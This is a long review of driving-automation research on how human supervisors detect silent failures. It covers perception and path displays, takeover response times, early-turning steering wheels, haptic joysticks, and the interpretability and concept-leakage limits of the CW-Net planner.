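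Drivers rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher on average with the boxes than with no graphics, on a scale where the highest score anyone gave was 7. The planned path mainly affected trust. Individual trust scores ranged from 0 to 91, and trust rose by about 16 points with the path alone and 21 with both graphics. That increase is worrying because these drivers were supervising a car that failed to respond to six hazards in a single drive.

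The effect on takeovers is much less clear. The main text does not report takeover rates by display. After adjusting for drivers' ratings and road conditions, the researchers found that the choice of display had no significant effect on whether people took over (p = 0.2). They calculated that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a useful one.

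The case for the displays therefore rests on a path analysis, which divides an effect into steps. In this model, the boxes raised awareness by 0.84 units, and each extra unit of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.51. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.43. The model also estimates any direct effect that did not pass through awareness. The last column below adds the two, which the paper does not do:

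| Display | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three effects through awareness were statistically significant, but none of the direct effects were. For the planned path, the direct effect and the effect through awareness cancel out, so the model provides little evidence that the path made drivers more likely to take over. The sum for the boxes is more encouraging, but all three sums are rough because the direct effects are so imprecise.

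The effects through awareness may also be exaggerated. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian will probably remember being more alert than someone who has just hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

Darkness and hidden hazards affected takeovers far more than the displays did. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about 9 times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it. Drivers also had 0.6 seconds less to spare at night. According to the paper's discussion, drivers had better situation awareness in the dark, but in its results table they rated their awareness lower.

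Awareness was 0.45 points lower with both graphics than with the boxes alone, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the two together overloaded drivers. This is plausible, but they didn't measure workload with a questionnaire. They recorded brain and muscle activity, but their models linking the displays to these signals through awareness fitted the data poorly.

The takeover rate may also overstate how safe the drivers were. The simulator counted any intervention before the collision as a success and skipped the rest of the event, so drivers never had to avoid the hazard. They took over with about 1.1 seconds less to spare for hidden hazards than for visible ones. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time, and a hard stop takes roughly 12 metres once the brakes are fully on. Many of the takeovers counted as successes for hidden hazards would therefore probably have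 come too late for the car to stop.

The results also do not show whether the displays caused needless takeovers. The researchers classed interventions outside the staged events as errors but did not compare how often they occurred with each display.

### What it takes to notice an omission

A missing box is hard to notice because nothing appears, flashes or changes colour. To notice it, the driver has to look at both the road and the graphics. A head-up display makes this easier by placing the box on the object, so one glance covers both. With a screen in the centre console, the driver would have to look back and forth and match the objects from memory. A driver looking at a phone wouldn't notice the missing box on either display.

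Drivers also have to know which missing boxes matter. In the Guangzhou simulator, the display matched the car's normal driving and left out a box only when the researchers staged a failure. Detections from real networks can flicker, as they did in the Ulm videos. If a driver passes 1,000 people and vehicles an hour and the display misses 1% of them, the driver will see ten missing boxes an hour, nearly all on objects the car was never going to hit. The driver may soon stop caring about them.

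The planned path could help here, since failing to mark a person matters most when the car's path leads towards them. This is a good reason to show both the path and the boxes, although showing both did no better than the boxes alone in the experiment. Six drivers in each combination are too few to be conclusive, and a less cluttered design might work better.

Some hazards leave the driver little time to notice a mistake on the display. When a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian, no box is missing from the display until the pedestrian steps out, and everything shown may be correct. A driver who slows down beforehand is relying on knowledge of what parked vehicles can hide.

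### Showing the car's limits or the surrounding traffic

Drivers can gain time by reading the traffic before anything goes wrong. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, tests whether displays encourage this. At the University of Toronto, 48 participants, half of them novice drivers, supervised a simulated car that steered itself and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. They could also do a word-matching task on a tablet.

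The system could brake only gently, at up to about 2.9 m/s², so the driver had to step in if the vehicle ahead braked hard at close range. One group could see only whether the automation was on. A second group had a capability display that drew up to four bars across the road to show how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the system could no longer cope. When the system could not cope, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and the car beeped. The third group had the same display and warnings, plus a small map showing the relevant vehicles, their possible paths and where they might conflict.

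Each driver encountered eight situations with early clues to what might happen. In one, a truck slowed in the right-hand lane and a car closed in behind it, which suggested that the car might pull out in front of the driver. Three raters judged from video recordings whether drivers acted before the other car signalled, or at least prepared to act, for example by moving a foot towards the brake.

Compared with the basic display, the odds of acting or preparing early were 2.6 times as high with the traffic map and lower by a factor of 3.8 with the capability display. The 16 drivers with the capability display never acted early in their 128 situations, although some prepared. They were slower to look at the clues, and once the clues appeared, they spent more of their time looking at the tablet than either other group did.

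They also trusted the automation more than the group with the basic display and found it more useful. When they had to intervene, they kept a larger minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than that group, and the drivers with the traffic map kept the largest gap. The capability display therefore seems to have made people wait for the alert, which gave them enough warning to respond fairly well. The three groups did not differ significantly in workload.

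The alert was right every time. It would not come in a silent failure, and drivers who had learned to wait for it might then respond later than drivers who had never had it. He and colleagues warn about this kind of overreliance, but they did not measure it by making the alert fail.

The traffic map was also perfect, because the researchers took its contents from the simulator. It showed only the vehicles that mattered to the developing conflict. The map gave drivers correct information about the road, whereas Wang's boxes showed them what the car had got wrong. A real map of this kind would need data from other vehicles or roadside equipment, because one built only from the car's own sensors would omit any vehicle the car had missed.

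### Failures that the road gives away

Drivers can sometimes predict a failure from cues on the road, even when the car gives no warning. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis from the same Toronto laboratory, compared failures with and without such cues. Hopkins taught 36 drivers how the automation worked and where it was likely to fail, then had each supervise four simulated drives.

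In the predictable failure, the car followed the white line at the edge of the road into a right-turn lane at an intersection when it should have gone straight on. Anyone who was watching and knew about this weakness could have anticipated the failure from a sign 184 metres before the intersection, a street light and several buildings. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason.

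Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when the failure was predictable. But the cues helped only if drivers understood what they meant. Hopkins designed another failure, at a left-turn intersection, that was meant to be predictable, but had to leave it out of the analysis partly because participants could not predict it. A manufacturer could make the same mistake by assuming that a weakness obvious to its engineers would be obvious to drivers.

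Each driver completed two drives with no display and two with either a takeover request or a reliability gauge. The takeover request came 6 seconds before the failure. The seven-bar gauge, modelled on Helldin's, fell step by step and also beeped 6 seconds before the failure. Both displays improved takeovers compared with no display. For predictable failures, drivers with the gauge seemed to take over sooner and more smoothly than those with the takeover request.

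Hopkins recognised that the gauge had an unfair advantage. It was visibly falling at least 26 seconds before the failure, and it never fell without a failure following. A falling gauge might also prompt a driver to look up and find the intersection, whereas on the straight road there was nothing to find. In a truly silent failure, the gauge would stay full and the driver could rely only on watching the road.

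### How quickly drivers catch a silent steering failure

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how long drivers take to respond when an automated car fails without warning. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on a bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph). At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering became slightly wrong and the car began to drift. Participants took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

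The researchers defined the severity of each failure by F, the number of seconds before the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. F ranged from 2.2 to almost 20 seconds. Each person completed 192 trials. During half of them, they also counted target letters that they heard, a task that required thought but not vision.

Without the listening task, the average results fitted a straight line:

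time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

The response time is whatever has gone by the time the driver takes over:

response time = F − time left = 0.64 × F − 0.33

If the car will leave the road in 3 seconds, the average driver takes over after 1.6 seconds, with 1.4 seconds to spare. If it will leave in 6 seconds, the driver takes over after 3.5 seconds, with 2.5 to spare. Drivers respond more slowly to gradual failures, so each additional second before the car leaves the road adds only about a third of a second to the safety margin. This is possibly because a slow drift takes longer to become convincing evidence that something is wrong.

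The listening task reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds and probably made the timing of responses around 10% more variable. Drivers doing the task also turned the wheel about 12% less for the same time remaining. These effects are small on average but matter when a driver responds unusually late. About 61% of the variation was between trials by the same driver, and 35% was between drivers, so choosing quick drivers would leave most of the variation.

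Drivers left the road in only 9 trials, about 0.25% of the total. Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict how often other drivers would do so, counting any takeover with less than half a second left as too late:

| Time until the car leaves the road | Too late, no other task | Too late, with the listening task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| More than 4 seconds | about 0.5% | about 1.5% |

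The researchers treat these figures as a lower limit because the road was empty, participants were looking ahead, and they had good reason to expect a failure in every trial. Earlier research on takeover requests suggests that drivers respond about a second more slowly the first time they experience one. On two ordinary British bends, a car that stopped turning would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds (rural road, 60 mph) and 2.7 seconds (motorway, 70 mph). With the extra second, the share of these failures that the model predicts would end with the car out of its lane rises sharply, to more than 75%.

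### Three seconds at 100 km/h

These measurements make it possible to estimate how much of a warning a driver can use. Suppose the first sign of a mistake appears 3 seconds before the car would hit something or leave the road. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 83 metres in that time. The Leeds response time covers noticing the problem, interpreting it and taking control, because the experiment could not separate these steps. After taking control, drivers needed another 0.64 seconds on average to reach their maximum steering angle.

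| Stage | Time used | Distance covered | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, interpret and take control | 1.59 seconds | 44 metres | 1.41 seconds, 39 metres |
| Turn the wheel fully | 0.64 seconds | 18 metres | 0.77 seconds, 21 metres |

An alert driver who expects the failure therefore has about three-quarters of a second for the steering to take effect. Braking alone would probably not be enough. To stop within the 39 metres left at takeover, the car would have to slow at about 9.8 m/s², close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, and the brakes would have to reach full force instantly.

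If surprise adds a second to the response, the driver has only 0.41 seconds left at takeover, and the car reaches the hazard about 0.2 seconds before the driver finishes the steering movement. This estimate of the margin is rough because the response times come from a car drifting at 18 mph, and the calculation applies them to a much higher speed and to any kind of hazard.

A display is unlikely to make anyone turn the wheel faster, but it might show the mistake earlier. If the planned path looked wrong 2 seconds before the car began to drift, the driver would have 5 seconds in total. By the Leeds formula, 2.13 seconds would then remain at takeover. A surprised driver would still have about half a second left after turning the wheel, or 14 metres at this speed. This assumes that they were looking at the path when it changed and responded to a line on the windscreen as quickly as to a car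 already drifting.

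## Letting the driver feel or see the next steering movement

The Guangzhou simulator showed drivers the car's plan as a line on the road. The controls can also show the plan, since drivers already know what it means when a steering wheel turns left. Two experiments used the controls to show supervisors the system's command. In one, the steering wheel turned a second before the car did, and in the other, a joystick moved under the supervisor's hand.

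### A steering wheel that turns early

Software can usually forecast how the car will steer because the motion planner chooses a path several seconds ahead. *Looking Ahead* (Johns, Mok and colleagues, 2017) reports that steering can be predicted about 5 seconds ahead if the sensor readings don't change suddenly. In the paper's "Physical Anticipatory Steering", the steering wheel showed the angle planned for one second later, while the road wheels followed the plan for the present moment. This requires steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels.

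The researchers chose a one-second lead because it was long enough to notice and short enough for drivers to connect the wheel's movement with the turn that followed. Human drivers also look towards the inside of a bend about a second before they enter it, and the researchers wanted the wheel to show where the car was about to go, as a driver's gaze does.

When the steering wheel turns ahead of the road wheels, a driver who grabs it is holding it at an angle the road wheels haven't reached. The prototype turned the road wheels to match as fast as possible, which could jerk the car in a sharp turn. Johns and colleagues therefore built a second version with 179 lights around the rim. The lit pattern turned one second before the road wheels, while the steering wheel stayed in step with them.

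Sixty adults with an average age of 43 supervised a simulated car on a highway for about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly gave them the early wheel, the lights or an ordinary wheel, and told some to keep their hands on the wheel and others to keep them off. After several uneventful manoeuvres, the car failed to detect the lane markings and followed another vehicle onto an exit ramp. An audio prompt 12 seconds earlier had reminded drivers to stay on the highway.

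### What one second of preview was worth

On average, drivers with the early wheel switched off the automation 1.12 seconds after the road wheels began to turn, compared with 1.61 seconds for drivers with an ordinary wheel. Drivers with the early wheel also strayed less. The centre of their car stayed an average of 0.79 metres inside the lane boundary, compared with 0.29 metres for those with an ordinary wheel. The lights made no significant difference, perhaps because people associate the car's motion with the wheel and had too little time to learn a new signal.

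The early steering wheel began moving a second before the road wheels turned, and its drivers took over 2.12 seconds after that first movement. The extra second of warning made their takeovers only about half a second faster. Some drivers may have noticed the wheel but waited to see what the car did. Others may have missed it, since a highway lane change needs only a small steering movement, which the researchers found easy to feel but hard to see. Even so, drivers with their hands on the wheel did not respond significantly faster than those with their hands off it (p = 0.094). With about ten people for each combination of wheel and instruction, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

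It is less clear whether the preview helped anyone catch a mistake they would otherwise have missed. Six people let the car take the exit, and Johns and colleagues do not report which wheel they had. The comparison of response times left out these six and the people who took over before the wheel could have shown them anything. That left 46 people, judging from the reported statistics. The early responders had probably seen the vehicle ahead leaving and guessed that their car would follow, so the comparison excluded some of the people who best anticipated the mistake.

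The researchers never asked drivers to predict what the car would do, but inferred from the faster takeovers that drivers had recognised the problem earlier. They had also hoped that a preview would increase trust and reduce unnecessary takeovers during the earlier manoeuvres. Few people intervened in those manoeuvres, whichever steering wheel they used, and ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. If that result holds in a larger sample, it is reassuring for a Level 2 car, because drivers responded faster without becoming more trusting.

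The reminder to stay on the highway made the mistake unusually easy to recognise. A wheel turning right signals trouble only if the driver knows the car should go straight. On a bend, the driver would expect the wheel to turn and would have to judge whether it was turning far enough.

### Feeling a command through a passive hand

Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) explain in *Embodied Supervision* why touch might help. People who steer know their own command directly, because the brain keeps a copy of the instruction it sends to the muscles and the hands feel the resulting movement, so they can predict what the vehicle will do and notice when it does something else. This is also thought to be why drivers rarely get carsick when their passengers do. Supervisors have to work out the automation's command from the vehicle's motion. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated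 driving* suggests that losing this predictive signal may be why people look further ahead when automation steers.

Gilbert and colleagues hypothesised that a supervisor whose hand rested on a moving control would recover some of this ability. They illustrated the idea with an operator who uses a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. If r is the target's position, y is the cursor's position and u is the speed that the operator commands, then, ignoring reaction time:

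u = K × (r − y), so r = y + u/K

The researchers set K to 4.3 per second, so if the operator is moving the cursor right at 8.6 centimetres per second, the target must be 2 centimetres to its right. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to assume it is already on the target. In a simulation with a 0.14-second reaction delay, using the command as well as the cursor reduced the error in estimating the target's position by about 30%.

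The experiment tested this with 10 people aged 20 to 26, in a task that did not involve driving. The experimenter played the part of the automation and followed one of three moving targets with the cursor, occasionally switching to another target as the two crossed. Participants watched the targets and pressed a key to show which one they thought the experimenter was following. Each person did three 90-second trials: one in which they could neither see nor feel the experimenter's joystick move, one in which they could see it move, and one in which they rested a hand on a joystick linked to it.

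| Access to the command | Share of time with the correct target selected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Seeing the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Feeling the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

Accuracy differed significantly only between feeling the joystick and seeing it. Accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher when drivers felt the joystick than when they had no access, but this could be chance. The researchers report no significant difference in delay.

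Practice may explain some of the difference between touch and sight. Participants had practised the task without the joystick and with a hand on it, but not while watching it, and some said watching it distracted them. However, the experimenter followed the target less accurately when the joysticks were linked, partly because of the extra weight. This made the supervisor's task harder and may have hidden some of the benefit of touch.

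The researchers introduced no faults, so they did not measure how often people detected them. Recognising a new target is somewhat like noticing that a car has begun to follow the wrong lane line, but a supervisor also has to decide whether the change is a mistake. Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace the experimenter with a motor and later to use footage from automated vehicles.

### How this differs from sharing control

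In *Embodied Supervision*, the supervisor can feel the system's steering command but cannot adjust it without taking over. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together by applying force to the same wheel. Some road cars have a form of this called cooperative steering, in which the lane-centring system stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) report in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that Ford's and Nissan's systems worked this way at the time of their research, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not.

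Unlike the early wheel, which showed what the automation would do next, a shared wheel usually conveys what it is doing now. Feeling the current command can still help when the automation fails without warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people oversaw an automated car in virtual reality as it overtook traffic at 50 km/h. They controlled only the steering. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With shared control, people responded sooner and kept a longer minimum time to collision than when a push on the wheel switched the automation off.

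This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of feeling the command, because people could feel the automation's force on the wheel in both versions. The researchers also used a different signal to detect responses in each version, which may explain some of the difference in timing. The participants' comments are more relevant. Some said gentle forces helped them understand what the car was about to do, while strong forces and unnecessary jerks felt intrusive.

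To feel the steering command, a driver has to let the wheel move, and the system can register a firm grip as an attempt to take over. A Tesla driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) said the system disengaged when it jerked the wheel under their hands. A display that relies on touch would need to distinguish a hand resting on the wheel from one correcting the steering.

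### When the car should steer and doesn't

If the car's mistake is to do nothing, the wheel stays still and the supervisor has nothing to feel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, staged such failures on a test track. After 30 minutes of reliable supervised driving, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car neither steered around it nor gave a warning. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

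*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Almost all of those who crashed had expected the car to act. Holding the wheel could not correct that expectation, because a wheel held straight feels the same whether the car is about to steer or has failed to detect the object.

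Suppose that a car normally starts to steer around an obstacle 3 seconds before reaching it. With one second of preview, the steering wheel would turn 4 seconds before the obstacle. Until then, a motionless wheel is consistent with a good plan. After that, only a driver who knows when the car usually starts to turn would recognize it as a warning. On the test track, the object came into full view only about 3 seconds before the car would reach it, so the preview could not have revealed the failure before the driver could see the object. A line drawn on the road, as in Guangzhou, is better because it shows more of the plan.

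The early wheel also doesn't preview braking. When another vehicle cut in during the highway drive, the driver got no preview because the car responded only by slowing down. In the Tempe crash, a steering preview could not have shown an attentive driver that the car would not brake.

Even when the wheel does move, it shows the driver what the car plans to do but not why. If the car heads for the wrong exit, the driver can steer back without knowing the reason. But to anticipate the same mistake elsewhere, the driver needs to know that the car had lost the lane markings and was following another vehicle. Without the reason, the driver might also override a correct but unexpected manoeuvre, such as one that avoids something the driver hasn't seen.

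### Plans that change suddenly

The preview in the highway experiment was always right because the simulator replayed steering from a recorded drive. Real planners keep recalculating. Some produce several possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one, so a small change in the scores can switch the car to a different path. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures how much plans shift by comparing where successive plans place the car at the same future moment.

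The planner MomAD favours the candidate path closest to its previous plan. On a standard set of recorded drives, its successive plans still differed by an average of 0.30 metres at one second ahead and 0.78 metres at three. On a set of turns, with plans reaching 6 seconds ahead, MomAD reduced this difference by 0.97 metres, or about a third, compared with an earlier planner. That implies a drop from roughly 2.9 metres to 1.9. These figures are averages, so they do not show how often a plan changes abruptly.

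If the car's plan changes during the one-second preview, the steering wheel may turn and then turn back without the car following it, which drivers would experience as a false alarm. The car may also have to swerve for something it has only just detected. Keeping the preview would then delay the swerve by a second, during which the car would travel 28 metres at 100 km/h. In an emergency, the only acceptable choice is to swerve at once without the preview.

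The early wheel therefore works best for mistakes the planner settles on in advance, such as taking the wrong exit. It would give little or no warning if the car suddenly swerved to avoid an object that wasn't there. A steadier planner would make the preview more dependable, and Song and colleagues report 26% fewer collisions on their set of turns. But favouring the previous path could make a planner slower to abandon a bad one.

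### Tests on real roads

Johns and colleagues wanted to test their steering wheel in a real automated car, where vibration and the driver's own movement might make it harder to feel. No replication of either experiment in a real vehicle appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

The closest road test is older and used a screen. In *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues studied a display of the bend ahead, which drivers could compare with the road to check whether the car had detected it. In two experiments in Germany, each with 24 people, a trained driver secretly steered while participants believed the car was automated. A hat with side flaps blocked their view of the driver.

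On most of the 29 bends in the first experiment, a majority of participants wanted to check such a display. In the second, participants preferred a picture based on the bend's shape to one that also changed with the car's speed. These findings are useful for designing a preview that people can compare with the road at a glance, but the researchers staged no failures. They suggested testing what drivers would do if the display showed a straight road as the car approached a sharp bend.

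## How CW-Net turns a planner's reasons into readable concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, is meant to show supervisors why the car is about to do something. A steering wheel that turns early shows them only what the car will do. CW-Net replaces the last stage of a motion planner so that the planner has to choose a path using scores for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The supervisor sees the same scores as percentages on a screen.

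Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and Motional, released a preprint about CW-Net in November 2024 and published the paper in *Nature* on September 2, 2026. The two versions differ in their online experiments and in their description of the training data, so it matters which version a number comes from.

### How the original planner chooses

The planner in the preprint does not work from raw camera images. It starts from a scene description, s, which lists the road users that the perception software has found, along with the car's own state, the map and the route. Four parts then process it:

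- The scene encoder, H, turns s into a set of numbers, h, that summarises the scene.
- The trajectory generator, G, produces k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ. In the preprint, k is 146.
- The scene-trajectory encoder, E, combines h with one candidate, τᵢ, to give another set of numbers, zᵢ, which represents following that path in that scene.
- The reward layer, R, turns zᵢ into a single score, rᵢ, which estimates how closely the candidate resembles human driving.

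The planner follows the candidate with the highest score:

rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

The researchers trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from examples what the drivers were trying to achieve. Nobody wrote a rule for stopping behind a stationary vehicle. An engineer can read the final scores, but they show only that the planner ranked one path above another.

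### What CW-Net puts in place of the reward layer

CW-Net removes R and adds two parts. The concept classifier, C, turns zᵢ into a list of scores, cᵢ, with one score for each concept. A new reward layer, R′, then turns those scores into a reward, r′ᵢ:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The planner again follows the candidate with the highest reward. The concept scores are logits, which can be any positive or negative number. For a concept that can occur alongside others, the usual conversion to a probability is:

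probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of −3 becomes 5%. The screen shows these percentages for the chosen trajectory.

Researchers call this kind of design a concept bottleneck. It forces a model to make its prediction from concepts that people can understand, which experts usually define in advance (MIT, *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, 2026).

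### Why "stop" wins in a small example

Suppose that a planner has only two candidates, stopping and continuing, and that R′ multiplies each of three concept scores by a fixed weight and adds the results. All the numbers here are invented:

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car stops | Score if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
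| Close to cyclist | 0.5 | −3 | −3 |

reward for stopping = (1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −3) = 1

reward for continuing = (1 × −1) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −3) = −1.5

The car stops because stopping wins by 2.5 points. "Approaching stopped vehicle" contributes 3 points to that margin, "close to another vehicle" subtracts 0.5, and the cyclist concept makes no difference.

The screen would show 88% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 73% for "close to another vehicle" and 5% for "close to cyclist". A driver would correctly take the first as the reason for stopping, but might well take the second as another reason, even though it counted towards continuing. The percentages show how strongly each concept is active for the chosen path. To know which concept determined the choice, the driver would also need the weights and the scores for the rejected path.

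### Two training signals

Kenny and colleagues froze H, G and E and trained C and R′ together, using two kinds of correct answer.

C learned from labels that describe the type of scenario, such as "close to cyclist", which tie each score to a name. R′ learned from the trajectories the original planner chose. Its penalty, the cross-entropy loss, grows as CW-Net gives the original choice a lower probability. In the example, a margin of 2.5 points corresponds to a 92% probability of stopping. The penalty would be 0.08 if the original planner had also stopped, and 2.58 if it had continued.

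CW-Net therefore learns to copy the original planner, including its mistakes. This is useful for a supervisor, who needs to understand the car as it is. But once CW-Net is installed, it makes the choices, and its scores explain those choices. The scores explain the original planner only to the extent that CW-Net copies it accurately. According to the preprint, CW-Net's choices matched the original planner's 94 to 95% of the time.

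Freezing the encoders also limits what C can detect. If H and E discard a fact about the scene, or never receive it, concept training cannot recover it.

### The effect on driving

The researchers compared CW-Net with the original planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded driving. The simulations were closed-loop, so each choice a planner made affected the situation it faced next. In the preprint, their results differed by less than 1% on every measure. Tomov gives the same figure in Motional's account of the published paper.

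The planner picks a different candidate from the original in one choice out of twenty, but its driving differs less than that rate would suggest, probably because many of the 146 candidates are nearly the same.

The comparison shows that adding concepts did little harm to this planner, an early experimental one. It was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge but somewhat weak at starting from a stop. A better planner might make finer distinctions that are harder to capture in a short list of concepts.

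### How often the concepts are right

The preprint's figures for the concepts are much less impressive. On data the researchers had kept out of training, the averages across concepts were:

- accuracy of 54%;
- precision of 23%, meaning that when CW-Net reported a concept, it was right 23% of the time;
- recall of 77%, meaning that it reported 77% of the cases where the concept applied;
- an F1 score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect.

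A single yes-or-no concept with exactly these rates would apply to about 16 of every 100 scenes. CW-Net would report it in 55 scenes, correctly in 13 of them, and would miss it in about 4. About three of every four reports would be false, so a supervisor could not rely on a reported concept to learn what was on the road.

Scores for individual concepts also vary widely around the average. The preprint gives an F1 score of 0.82 for a concept labelled SLOW and 0.00 for "close to cyclist". A follow-up analysis by Kenny and colleagues found that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists, so more cyclist scenes would not have helped while the encoders stayed frozen. This explains the zero score better than their other suggestions, which were that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists or that a training technique meant to compensate for rare cases may not have worked.

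These figures all come from the 2024 preprint. For the published paper, MIT News reports training on 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts, and says the dataset's size made the concepts accurate in many settings. That number falls within the preprint's range of 70.5 million to 423 million training examples. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results still show errors in classifying concepts.

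A concept can correctly explain the planner's decision even when it misdescribes the road. For example, if the planner stops on an empty road because it has treated the road as having a stopped vehicle ahead, "approaching stopped vehicle" is the right explanation. Supervisors have the most to gain in this case, because the mismatch between the concept and the road exposes the car's mistake. But this depends on the concept's score measuring what its name suggests. If the score is often high when no vehicle has stopped ahead, it may be tracking something broader, such as any scene in which human drivers tended to slow down. The supervisor would then think the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle when it had only a less specific reason to slow down.

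### What "causally faithful" guarantees

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful" and that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". This is clearly true in one respect, because R′ receives only the concept scores, so nothing can affect the planner's choice of path without passing through them. An explanation that a program writes after the decision need not reflect what caused it, which may have been one weakness of the spoken explanations in Kaufman's experiment.

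Even this guarantee did not cover every road test. For the situation where the car stopped near parked vehicles, the preprint used a variant that ran the concept classifier alongside the decision, so the classifier's scores did not feed into the decision. The concept could still coincide with the stopping, but the design did not ensure it.

Where the scores do feed into the decision, a harder problem is that they may contain information their labels don't mention, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that continuous scores let the final layer use information about other concepts or about the answer itself. For example, a score labelled "close to cyclist" might also reflect how sharply a path brakes. The planner could use that information while the supervisor saw only a percentage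 for cyclists.

To match the original planner 94 to 95% of the time, CW-Net's concept scores probably have to carry details of each path that the concept labels don't describe. Whether the car is close to a cyclist now doesn't depend on which path it takes next, so a score that held only that fact would be the same for all 146 candidate paths and couldn't help R′ choose between them. Other concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", do depend partly on the path. But if C could output only yes or no for each concept, three concepts would give just eight combinations, and many candidates would tie.

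Percentages can also hide differences that affect R′, because R′ uses logits. If the cyclist concept is at 4% for one path and 1% for another, both look negligible on a screen, but their logits differ by 1.42, about 12 times the difference between 50% and 53%. With the weight of 0.5 from the example, this would shift the margin by 0.7 points, enough to settle a close decision.

### Measuring leakage

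The standard measures compare a predicted concept with its true value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines concept-task leakage as the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the final answer, beyond what the true concept carries. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. In symbols, if Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is here the true one, Y is the answer and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, there is concept-task leakage when:

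I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Checking whether the concepts are accurate does not show whether they leak hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar concept and task scores but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which a classifier receives only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If it can still predict the answer, those concepts must be carrying hidden information.

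Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its predictions either. *Measuring What Matters* reports a concept-task leakage of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's leakage was lower because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts did not explain the prediction.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of models that identify birds, also measured how much worse a predictor does when it gets rounded concepts instead of continuous scores. Researchers could test CW-Net the same way by rounding each concept to yes or no, training a new final layer on the rounded values, and counting how often it still picked the original trajectory. A large drop in agreement would show that the planner had relied on differences of degree that the concept names don't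 explain. Some of these could be harmless, such as how close a cyclist is.

### A test of CW-Net's own design

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested whether the concepts that apply to a situation are the ones that drive CW-Net's output. They used a simple driving simulation with three concepts (left, right and straight) and an aircraft simulation with four, two of which apply at any time. Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net paper, also co-wrote this paper.

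The researchers took similar situations that differed in one respect, such as a left bend and a straight road, and combined concept scores from both. They passed these combinations through the final layer to measure how much each concept changed the output. A concept that applies to neither situation should have almost no effect.

| Simulation and method | Accuracy of the concepts | Share of the effect from concepts that apply |
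|---|---|---|
| Driving, CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1% |
| Driving, revised method | 92.6% | 89.8% |
| Aircraft, CW-Net | 91.2% and 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Aircraft, revised method | 95.7% and 99.3% | 94.5% |

(The aircraft simulation has two accuracy figures because its concepts come in two pairs.)

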